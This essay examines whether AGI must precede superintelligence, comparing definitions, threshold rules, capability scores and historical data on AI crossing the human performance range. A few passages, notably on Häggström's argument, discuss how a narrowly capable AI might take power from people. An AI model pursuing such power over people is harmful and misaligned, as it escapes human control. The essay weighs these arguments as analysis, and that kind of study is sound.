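# Does AGI come before superintelligence? Sequential stages or parallel capability frontiers

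## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and three senses of "first"

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often sort AI systems, existing and imagined, into three levels. Narrow AI does one task or a family of related tasks, such as translating text or playing a board game. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* explains that it cannot apply what it has learned to other kinds of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) performs at about the level of a median human on most cognitive, as opposed to physical, tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. These levels seem to imply an order of events. SlashGear's *How Close Are We To AI Superintelligence?*, a popular explainer, says without qualification that technology has to achieve AGI before superintelligence is possible.

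The claim that AGI comes before superintelligence is partly true by definition and partly a prediction. The definitions of both terms have also changed enough that two people who agree on every fact about AI can still disagree about which comes first.

### Where the terms came from

Both upper levels go back to 1997. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. (The date comes from a reference entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala.) *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) traces the idea further back, to the "ultraintelligence" of I. J. Good, the mathematician who first described an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in AISafety.info's *What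 is "superintelligence"?*, requires the intellect to exceed "the cognitive performance of humans" by a wide margin in nearly every domain that matters. This definition no longer mentions the best human brains, so the bar appears a little lower.

The term "AGI" was coined twice. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 article on military technology for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could do the work of a human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who did not know of Gubrud's article, later suggested it as a book title. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates his suggestion to 2001. Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the book, recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that it was around 2002. Goertzel's provisional title was "Real AI", which he thought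 too controversial, and he did not much like "AGI" either. The other candidate was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used as the opposite of "narrow AI". Goertzel objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" for John Searle's question of whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

Gubrud's phrase "rival or surpass" sets a minimum for AGI but no maximum, which has caused trouble ever since. *Four Phases of AGI*, a post for policymakers, criticizes the use of the term for everything from advanced chatbots to incomprehensibly superhuman intelligence. Google (2025) also sets no upper limit, defining AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's charter sets a higher minimum, requiring "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, point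 out that definitions of this kind leave open whether to compare AI with the best human at each task, a human picked at random, or an average.

### Performance against generality

The ladder combines two quantities, performance and generality. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates them. Performance (depth) is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality (breadth) is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance. The paper arranges the two in a grid, with examples that date from 2023 and a light revision in 2024.

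| Performance level | Bar | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
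| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; this cell is ASI |

From level 2 up, a system is compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most tasks, though it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues think that level 2, "Competent AGI", fits most older ideas of AGI, while OpenAI's definition belongs nearer level 4. ASI is the last cell in the same column, so superintelligence is the highest level of AGI on this grid rather than a separate category.

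The narrow column had entries up to the last row, while the general column had entries only in the first. So in one sense, superhuman AI arrived before AGI. Nobody thinks this refutes the ladder, because a narrow superhuman system, such as a chess engine, beats the best humans in one domain but has no general ability.

The grid has five grades of performance but only two of generality, so a system that mastered half of all cognitive tasks would have no obvious place in it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes this criticism to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who grade generality in five steps too in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, rather than assigning it to a single cell. They would give the same tests to a representative sample of adults with at least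 an upper secondary education and report, for each faculty, what share of the sample the system beats.

Such a list of levels, one per domain, is a capability profile. Jaggedness is the unevenness of a profile compared with a human's. Turning a profile into a verdict such as "this is AGI" still requires a rule, and Morris and colleagues declined to set one.

### How far above humans superintelligence stands

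*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report released in June and since revised, defines AGI as "Competent AGI" from the grid, meaning median human level on most cognitive tasks. Legg is again a co-author. He and his colleagues write that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, so they expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start.

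Their definition of ASI is much more demanding than the last row of the grid. The system has to beat large, well-coordinated groups of experts, not only every individual human, on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years, which is at least a hundred thousand expert-years, and an ASI that reliably does better in a year or less.

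The experts get only the technology and textbooks of 2010, because people grow more capable as their tools improve, and a bar set relative to humans would otherwise keep moving. Without this limit, in the extreme case, the experts could build an ASI and let it solve the problem for them. The report also considers a bar at which humans could add nothing to the system's performance, but sets it aside, partly because it may be far higher still.

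AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino-acid sequence, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, both fail this definition. Genewein and colleagues agree that each is superhuman, but only in a single domain, and artificial general superintelligence has to be general. As a guide to what "general" should mean, they use the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Excelling at one task barely changes that average. They do not try to compute the score for real systems.

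There is a wide gap between the abilities of a median person and those of a research field working for a decade. Genewein and colleagues concede that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks, which would fall between their two definitions, would arguably also be a kind of superintelligence, but they don't name this middle region.

### What "AGI comes first" can mean

The phrase can make a claim about definitions, about causes or about dates, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

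The definitional claim is that every ASI is also an AGI. This is trivially true if AGI is defined by a minimum level of ability with no maximum, because a system that beats everyone at virtually everything also matches the median person at most things. The claim implies very little about dates. The first AGI cannot arrive later than the first ASI, but they can arrive on the same day, as the same system. Similarly, every millionaire has at least a thousand dollars, but someone who wins the lottery while broke never spends a day with only a thousand. The definitional claim also depends on which definitions are used. A machine that answered every question better than any human but never acted on its own could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and still fall short of OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires a system to be "highly autonomous".

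The causal claim is that nobody can build ASI without AGI. AGI might be needed to do the remaining research, because it is too hard or too long for people, or as the system to build on, because an ASI is a scaled-up or modified AGI. Many similar-sounding statements are weaker because they don't make AGI a requirement. For example, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) write in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that ASI "could emerge" if AGI undergoes recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help to produce better AI systems, which then help more. This describes one route to ASI without ruling out others. Bostrom describes the loop as starting from a "seed AI", a machine intelligence that is sufficiently advanced and easy to modify, but this description leaves open whether a seed AI must also match the median human on most cognitive tasks.

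The temporal claim is that the world will go through a distinct period with AGI and without ASI. This claim is not very informative unless it specifies how long the period lasts. In the fast scenario that Bostrom sketches, the self-improvement loop takes weeks or hours, and an AGI period of a few hours would satisfy the claim without affecting anyone's plans.

The causal claim implies some version of the temporal one, since a builder has to exist before the thing it builds, though the gap may be tiny. The temporal claim does not imply the causal one, because AGI could arrive ten years before ASI and ASI could still come from research that did not depend on AGI.

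### Three views of the order

On the sequential view, AGI is a distinct stage that AI has to reach before ASI. Bostrom assumes this order in the abstract of his 1997 paper, where he asks how fast superintelligence will follow "once there is human-level artificial intelligence". His later work still describes a transition from the human level to something beyond, but leaves open whether it is abrupt or gradual. *Four Phases of AGI* draws a curve of general capability that rises through below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent AGI, and O'Neill and colleagues set out narrow AI, AGI and ASI as three levels. People who hold this view accept the definitional and temporal claims but differ on the causal one. SlashGear asserts it outright, whereas O'Neill and colleagues claim only a possible route.

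The continuum view treats AGI and ASI as regions on one scale of general ability, with no natural stop at the human level. Genewein and colleagues explicitly hold this view. They see no need to say exactly where AGI ends and ASI begins, because the Legg-Hutter score is continuous, and they think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems are counted. The essay Keep the Future Human likewise describes its categories as points along continuous spectra. *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses chess as an example: computers didn't reach human level on an exact day, and by the time they could crush the world champion, they were already past it.

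On a continuum, the definitional claim holds almost automatically, because higher levels include lower ones. The temporal claim holds only weakly, because general ability passes through the human range but has no particular reason to stay there. The continuum view does not need the causal claim. More of whatever brought a system to human level might take it further, and self-improvement is only one of four pathways that Genewein and colleagues discuss. The continuum and sequential views differ less than they seem to, since both place all of intelligence on a single axis and disagree about whether human level is a distinct stage along it.

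The parallel view drops the single axis. Breadth and superhuman depth advance at the same time, on partly separate frontiers, and progress in one capability can affect the rate of progress in another, an effect called coupling. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the familiar picture of subhuman narrow AI, then roughly human AGI, then superintelligence. It argues that an exponential curve of intelligence over time makes sense only if levels of intelligence can be placed in a linear order. Fletcher and Khan come close to the same position when they conclude that human-level intelligence is not a single threshold. The essay *Superintelligence is already here, today* takes the parallel view furthest, starting from calculation and memory, in which computers passed people long ago. Those abilities alone would not meet Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in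 practically every field.

Genewein and colleagues also partly accept this view. They allow that the capability profiles of real systems "may well be jagged" and that progress may be too.

Someone who takes the parallel view can accept the definitional claim without contradiction. The causal claim becomes a question about which skills a system, or a group of systems, needs in order to improve the others, and the answer may differ between abilities. The temporal claim no longer holds as a general rule. By the time a system's weakest abilities reach the human median, its strongest may be far beyond any expert's, so the period of AGI without ASI could be long or short, or might never happen.

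## How the order depends on where the thresholds are set

The date on which a capability profile becomes AGI or ASI depends on the threshold rule chosen. Four simple rules show how much this choice matters. Each sets a lower bar for AGI and a higher bar for ASI.

- Under the every-domain rule, a system passes when it reaches the bar in each domain.
- Under the average rule, it passes when its mean level across domains reaches the bar.
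- Under the weighted rule, some domains count for more than others in that mean.
- Under the chosen-set rule, it passes when it reaches the bar in a few strategically important domains, whatever its level elsewhere.

Under the every-domain rule, ASI cannot come before AGI. If abilities never fall, each domain reaches the human level no later than the superhuman level. So the last domain to reach the human level does so no later than the last domain to reach the superhuman level.

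The gap between the two dates depends on the slowest domains. If the same domain is last to reach both the human and the superhuman level, the gap is the time that domain takes to get from one to the other. If different domains are last, the gap is at most the time between levels for the domain that reaches the superhuman level last. The gap is zero if every other domain is already superhuman when a breakthrough carries the last one past both thresholds at once.

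### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Level 0 is the median human and level 3 is a large group of experts. AI starts at level 2 in mathematics and gains one level a year. In software it starts at level 1 and gains two levels a year. In learning on the job it starts at level −2, well below the median human, and gains one level a year.

| Rule | AGI (level 0) | ASI (level 3) |
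|---|---|---|
| Every domain | Year 2 | Year 5 |
| Average of the three | Already at the start | Year 2 |
| Weighted, with half the weight on learning | Year 0.2 | Year 2.6 |
| Mathematics and software only | Already at the start | Year 1 |

Both every-domain dates come from learning on the job, which reaches level 0 in year 2 and level 3 in year 5. The average starts at one third and rises by four thirds a year, so it reaches 3 in year 2. Giving learning half the weight and the other two domains a quarter each delays the dates when the average reaches 0 and 3. With all the weight on learning, those dates would be years 2 and 5, matching the every-domain dates.

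In year 2, the system is at level 4 in mathematics, 5 in software and 0 in learning. Someone using the average rule would call it superintelligent, while someone using the every-domain rule would say it had only just become AGI.

The chosen-set rule gives the earliest date for superhuman ability. In year 1 the system matches a large expert group in mathematics and software, but it is still worse than the median person at learning a job. It is a narrow superhuman system rather than an ASI, but it could still threaten a power grid. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes that some "strategically relevant AI" can arrive before or after AGI. Its examples include a system that can run multi-stage cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure, and a "Recursive AI" that does all AI research and development without human input.

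The average rule's result depends on how the levels are spaced, a weakness the example doesn't show. There is no natural reason to put a poor learner two levels below the median rather than four. If learning started at −4, the average would start at −1/3, and the system would not initially count as AGI. The every-domain rule avoids part of this problem because it only considers whether each domain is above or below the bar, though the dates still depend on how fast each domain improves. The example also keeps those speeds fixed, although better software might speed up progress in the other domains.

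### When ASI could come first

AGI precedes ASI in every row of the table. This follows from the definitional claim, which holds when the same rule, with the same domains and weights, applies to both terms and ASI has the higher threshold. The order can reverse only if the two terms use different rules.

If software gained three levels a year instead of two, the average would reach 3 after 1.6 years, when learning on the job would still be below the median human. With the average rule for ASI and the every-domain rule for AGI, ASI would come about five months before AGI.

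Published definitions can apply different rules to AGI and superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks in all ten of their domains for AGI, but for superintelligence they follow Bostrom, whose "virtually all" domains leaves room for an exception. A system that far outclassed everyone at nearly everything but could not form lasting memories might therefore count as a superintelligence without ever having counted as an AGI. Whether anyone could build such a system is a separate question. Genewein and colleagues avoid this mismatch because their AGI threshold also allows exceptions.

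The height of the thresholds matters too. If AGI in the example meant level 2 in every domain, it would arrive in year 4, one year before ASI instead of three. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* says AGI is already here, by criteria the consultancy wrote in August 2025, and accuses others of moving the AGI threshold toward superintelligence. It criticizes Gary Marcus, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, among others, for a list of ten requirements he attached to a bet. Forrester's criteria are no more official than his, but the complaint has some merit, because an AGI threshold closer to the ASI threshold leaves less room for a separate AGI stage.

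### The ten-domain score

For Hendrycks and colleagues, an AGI has to be at least as versatile and as skilled at cognitive tasks as a well-educated adult. They score an AI on ten domains taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each domain contributes at most 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

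| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

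The total more than doubled between the two models, but the score for the weakest domain, long-term memory storage, stayed at zero. This domain covers tasks like recalling the name of someone the system "met" yesterday, or applying a formatting rule that a user explained earlier in the week. Someone who looked only at this domain would have seen no progress in those two years.

These scores are out of date. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The method doesn't depend on a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer model, but different graders may reach different totals.

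The total works like an average as a measure of progress, but as a test for AGI it requires 100%, which means full marks in every domain. No domain can contribute more than 10%, so superhuman mathematics cannot make up for missing memory. The cap also means that an AGI and an ASI would both get 100%, so the score cannot be used to tell them apart.

If someone set the AGI threshold at 90% instead, a system could reach it with high scores in most domains and no ability in one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total. They also admit that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, and that 100% describes someone who has mastered all the tested areas rather than a typical graduate. A 100% threshold is therefore a higher bar than the median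 human.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging because it lets strengths offset severe weaknesses. This is a fair criticism of the total as a gauge of progress, though it doesn't apply to the 100% threshold. Fourati's alternative is a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p, where s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak domains matter more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p approaches minus infinity. Lowering p therefore moves it from the average rule toward the every-domain rule.

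GPT-5 gets 58% at p = 1 (the figure from the first version of *A Definition of AGI*), 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and 0% at p = −0.5. Fourati averages the results over all p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

The 16% is an artifact of how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, which would make the geometric mean of its ten scores zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. That floor is arbitrary, and one a thousand times smaller would halve the 16%. The overall 24% also partly depends on it.

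Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test on which GPT-5 Pro scored about 18%, and that 7% is close to GPT-4's 6% on a different benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard. These are only two near matches, on tests with unrelated scales, so they are weak support.

Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses is partly an empirical question. Developers already compensate for missing long-term memory by putting long documents or entire codebases into a model's working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If the workaround became good enough, a score of zero for memory storage would matter much less in practice, and the case for averaging scores would be stronger.

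An average also depends on which tests go into it. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced three of the ten benchmarks averaged in its Intelligence Index, because the leading models had largely mastered them, with less familiar ones. This keeps the index useful for comparing current models, but if AGI were defined as a fixed score on such an index, the ability needed to reach that score would change whenever the tests did.

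### The Legg-Hutter measure

The Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues take as their guide, is a weighted rule over an infinite number of tasks. Legg published it with Marcus Hutter in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning a set of rules for how the world responds to the agent's actions and what rewards it gives. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth.

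The result is a single number, so any two thresholds on it come in a fixed order. But nobody can use the measure to date when systems will cross them, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Genewein and colleagues are more interested in the top of the scale, where a theoretical agent called AIXI gets the maximum score. AIXI is also incomputable, so real systems can only approximate it.

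AIXI also differs from the systems people usually argue about because it is a learning algorithm, not a trained model. Genewein and colleagues therefore say the proper comparison is with a language model's architecture and training method, judged by the score they accumulate over a lifetime of learning. Comparing AIXI with a finished model would be fair only if AIXI had seen the same training data. A more specialized system might still do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, because AIXI is guaranteed to win only when the set of tasks is broad enough.

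"All computable tasks" includes a vast number that no human will ever care about. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could restrict the set to tasks of "current and future human interest", or give those tasks more weight. Restricting the set would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. Even the original formula, the most universal measure available, involves a choice about how much each task counts, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language.

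### Whether the question of order is merely verbal

Such choices already produce conflicting verdicts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes a framework for judging claims about AGI. It grades a definition on whether it is testable, requires breadth, takes a clear position on autonomy and keeps a stable meaning over time, and on whom it compares AI with. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who may revise it and who profits from the verdict.

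Aguilera Briones applies the framework to the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can hold under definitions based on task performance, if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. It fails under the ten-domain definition and under definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The same systems rank only as "Emerging" on the grid from Morris and colleagues. Judging the claim under definitions based on replacing human workers requires evidence from the labor market.

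One person chose the definitions, graded them and ran the test. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may not hold for newer systems. The finding that the definitions disagree is easier to believe. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes current AI as superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others, and such a system could get almost any verdict, depending on the definition.

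In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning unless one specifies a family of tasks, a distribution that determines how often each task comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as computing power and time. Majumdar lists nine requirements, including breadth, transfer of skills between tasks and robustness, and argues that a system can satisfy them under one distribution of tasks and fail them under another.

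The proof uses one task that the system does well and one that it does badly. The system passes under a distribution that contains only the first task and fails under one that contains only the second. This shows that the verdict can depend on the distribution, but nobody would call a single task a test of generality. The proof doesn't show that the verdict changes between two broad and reasonable mixes of tasks.

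Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes to the mix can destroy a system's AGI status. The proof doesn't support this, because it works by adding tasks that the system fails until they make up a larger share than the definition tolerates. Only systems close to that limit are fragile in the way Majumdar describes. If a definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 1%, changing less than 4% of the mix cannot make the system fail the breadth requirement.

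A third result is more useful for the question of order. If any distribution of tasks is allowed, a system's worst expected performance equals its performance on its weakest task. Requiring a system to pass under every distribution therefore leads to the every-domain rule. Majumdar rejects this as a definition because a single impossible task would make every system fail. The rule is far too strict for an unlimited set of tasks, but its meaning is clear, and it is usable with ten agreed domains.

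Majumdar concludes that AGI timelines are "category errors" unless they specify the tasks and the method of evaluation. This is mostly right about dates, since in the example "AGI arrives in year 2" is true under the every-domain rule and false under the average rule.

AGI never comes after ASI if both are defined by the same distribution of tasks and the same measure of performance, with a higher bar for ASI. This holds for any distribution and measure, so two people who disagree about which tasks matter can still agree on the order, though their estimates of the time between AGI and ASI will differ. In the example, the climb from level 0 to level 3 would take a year and a half if only software counted, and three years if only learning on the job counted.

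Some arguments about the order are only about words, because both sides accept the same capability profile and apply different rules to it. Others are about what will happen, such as whether an AI will outdo a large group of expert mathematicians before it can learn an ordinary job as well as the median person. The answer could surprise people on either side, and it doesn't depend on what anyone calls the machine.

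The example can't settle the question because it assumes that each domain improves independently of the others. If superhuman mathematics required at least human-level learning, for instance, the example's schedule would be impossible, since mathematics reaches the level of a large expert group a year before learning reaches the median.

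## Whether superintelligence needs general intelligence first

The claim that nobody can build ASI without AGI is about dependencies of this kind. If some superhuman abilities are out of reach until certain general abilities are in place, the order of events is more than a matter of where people set thresholds. The case for such a dependency goes roughly like this:

1. An ASI has to outdo large groups of experts at virtually everything, including open-ended work such as scientific research or running a company.
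2. Developers can't train a system directly on most open-ended work, because examples are scarce and feedback is slow.
3. The system therefore has to do this work by generalizing from other tasks.
4. A system that generalizes well enough for this will already match the median person on most cognitive tasks.
5. So nobody gets an ASI without first getting an AGI.

Even if all of this is true, a single training run might still produce the general abilities and the superhuman ones together.

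A separate argument is about who does the building: people may need an AGI to design an ASI for them.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that machines will take over the design of machines goes back to I. J. Good (1966), who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this machine the last invention that people would ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

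Good's argument supports the sequence from AGI to ASI less than it might seem to. His machine already surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, so by most definitions it is a superintelligence before the explosion starts. A system that only matched the median person at designing AI couldn't start the explosion, because the median person can't design AI. The argument also depends on just one of the machine's abilities, which is designing machines. A system that was better at this than every engineer but bad at poetry and conversation would start the same process, if the process works at all.

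The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the basic argument to Good, but his own version starts from a lower level of machine intelligence. According to a critic who wrote up one of his talks for IEET, a technology think tank, Chalmers argued that there will soon be AI, soon followed by AI+ and then soon by AI++, in each case "absent defeaters" (unless something prevents it). The critic complained that Chalmers refused to define any of the three terms. The complaint is fair, because the step from AI to AI+ is short if "AI" means a machine as good as the best researchers, and long if it means a machine as good as the median person.

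Prinz (2013) explains that Chalmers expects AI+ to follow AI because whatever method produces AI will be extendable, so people can use it to go beyond ordinary human brains. Prinz thinks this reasoning is flawed. Some methods are easier to extend than others. Someone who trains neural networks can make the next one larger and give it more data, but someone who copied a human brain neuron by neuron might have no idea how to improve the resulting mind. This weakens Chalmers's argument because Prinz presents brain emulation as the basis for Chalmers's claim that AI is coming.

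### The argument from generalization

Developers can make an AI system good at a task by training it on the task itself, or by training it on other things and relying on what it learns to carry over. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, only to predict the next word of a text, but it also did well on many other language tasks without specific training. People are an extreme case of the second approach. Evolution and childhood give them language, planning and social skills, and as adults they use these to write software or run hospitals, which their distant ancestors never did.

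Training a system on the task itself achieves a lot where data is plentiful. Even people who stress generalization expect this approach to produce superhuman driving, and think it might automate most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. They expect it to fail for a job like chief executive, because decisions such as whom to hire and which markets to enter depend on the company, its competitors, governments, and how all of these will change over decades. Nobody can simulate that much of the world. There have also been too few chief executives to learn from, since reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, can take billions of steps on far simpler tasks.

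Psychology supports the point about feedback. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on human experts, including James Shanteau's list of professions whose members do or don't perform well. Weather forecasters, chess masters and mathematicians perform well, while court judges, stock brokers and intelligence analysts don't. A forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right, whereas an analyst faces a new situation each time and may never find out.

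This evidence supports the claim that such fields are hard to train for. But if experienced people in a field are hardly better than novices, an AI system doesn't need to be very good to beat them. The evidence also suggests that the obstacle for AI may be poor feedback rather than breadth itself, and some very broad tasks come with good feedback.

### Continual learning and open-ended work

Another version of the argument starts from what current systems lack. Developers train a large model on human data, fine-tune it, and freeze its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that this approach won't reach AGI. The missing capabilities they list include continual learning, which means gaining competence from experience without forgetting earlier skills, and reliable decision-making in interactive environments. They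 think some such additions will be necessary for AGI.

The same gaps could block superhuman work in open-ended fields. A research group that works on a problem for ten years learns which approaches fail, develops a feel for the subject and becomes much better at it. A frozen model begins every session with the abilities it had when training ended. If it can't build up expertise this way, it won't outdo ten years of work by tens of thousands of experts, and developers will have to solve continual learning before they can build an ASI.

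Good notes might be an adequate substitute for continual learning. Genewein and colleagues describe how papers, proofs, software tools and stored notes from one AI system can save later systems from redoing the work. They compare this to human culture, and mention that some people already count it as continual learning in a broad sense.

AI systems have also done research-level work in at least one open-ended field, mathematics, while their developers were still working on missing capabilities such as continual learning. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of manuscripts from a single batch of AI runs. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This is strong evidence against the view that nothing important can happen in open-ended fields until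 continual learning works. It is much weaker evidence about medicine or business strategy, where no program can check an answer and testing it in practice may take years.

### Superhuman ability without common sense

The argument about who builds ASI assumes that the builder must be fully general. Many abilities with large consequences may not require full generality, because a system can make up for a weakness with a strength that people lack. When chess programs first beat the world's best players, those players probably still had better intuition, but the programs could search far more positions. Go programs strong enough to beat any professional turned out to have weaknesses that intermediate players could exploit once they knew about them. Before anyone found these weaknesses, a Go teacher would have said that world-class play required the skills the programs lacked. An AI doing research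 without good taste in ideas might similarly succeed if it could try every promising idea at once.

Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics, applies this reasoning to common sense in *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument* (2021). He objects to citing silly AI mistakes, such as a camera system that followed a linesman's bald head instead of the football, as proof that dangerous AI is far off. He argues that "common sense" tends to be a label for whatever people still do better than machines. By that standard, AI will lack common sense until the moment AGI arrives, so the mistakes don't show how far away AGI is.

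Häggström's main claim is that AGI "may not be necessary" for a spiral of self-improvement to begin. He thinks the useful question is which abilities an AI needs to take power from people, and he guesses that AI design and language matter much more than board games. His example is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze. An AI system became superhuman at it, apparently without grasping that a box in a corner is stuck for good, which every human player quickly notices. Häggström sees no clear argument for why a bigger task, even taking over the world, couldn't work the same way.

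Sokoban is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The rules never change, the system can practice without limit, and nobody is trying to stop it. A system that tried to take power would face opponents who look for its blind spots, as the players who beat the Go programs did. Häggström shows only that the common-sense requirement hasn't been proved, which isn't evidence that it is false.

In the causal case, his point applies only to the system that helps build ASI, which may not need general ability. The finished ASI still needs it by definition. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* similarly observes that self-improvement could begin once AI is at human level in AI development, perhaps well before anyone recognizes it as human-level in general.

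### How long AI takes to cross the human range

Even if an ASI needs general ability first, there will be a distinct AGI stage only if AI spends some time near the human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that human abilities occupy a narrow band. A "village idiot" and Einstein seem far apart to people, but their brains are almost identical compared with the brains of other animals, let alone other possible minds. On this view, an AI that reaches the bottom of the human range will soon pass the top.

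AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, disputes this in *The range of human intelligence*. It cites a 1957 study in which the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, and a Putnam mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The gap is even wider on many tasks. For example, the median person can't contribute anything to an open problem in physics.

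The group also looked at how long AI took to cross the range of human performance in particular tasks. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) cover two of the oldest projects in AI. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) covers a third. AI Impacts (2020) also covers StarCraft, a video game, and ImageNet, a test of image recognition.

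| Task | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Superhuman, 2006 | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Superhuman, 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

AI Impacts uses 2006 as the chess date because a program's rating first passed the highest human rating that year. It doesn't use 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't prove that the winner is stronger overall.

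These figures are evidence that AI doesn't move quickly through the human range, at least in board games, and stronger evidence that it doesn't stop there. The best chess program had a rating of about 800 in 1957, 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in 2020. It gained about 43 points a year on the way through the human range and about 47 points a year above it. The earliest rating is unreliable and the comparison between human and computer ratings is rough, but there is no sign of a slowdown at the human level. Five months after a version of AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Go player, a new version appeared that won 89 of 100 games against that earlier version. Draughts programs did stop improving 13 years after they became superhuman, but only because they had reached the game's limit, perfect play.

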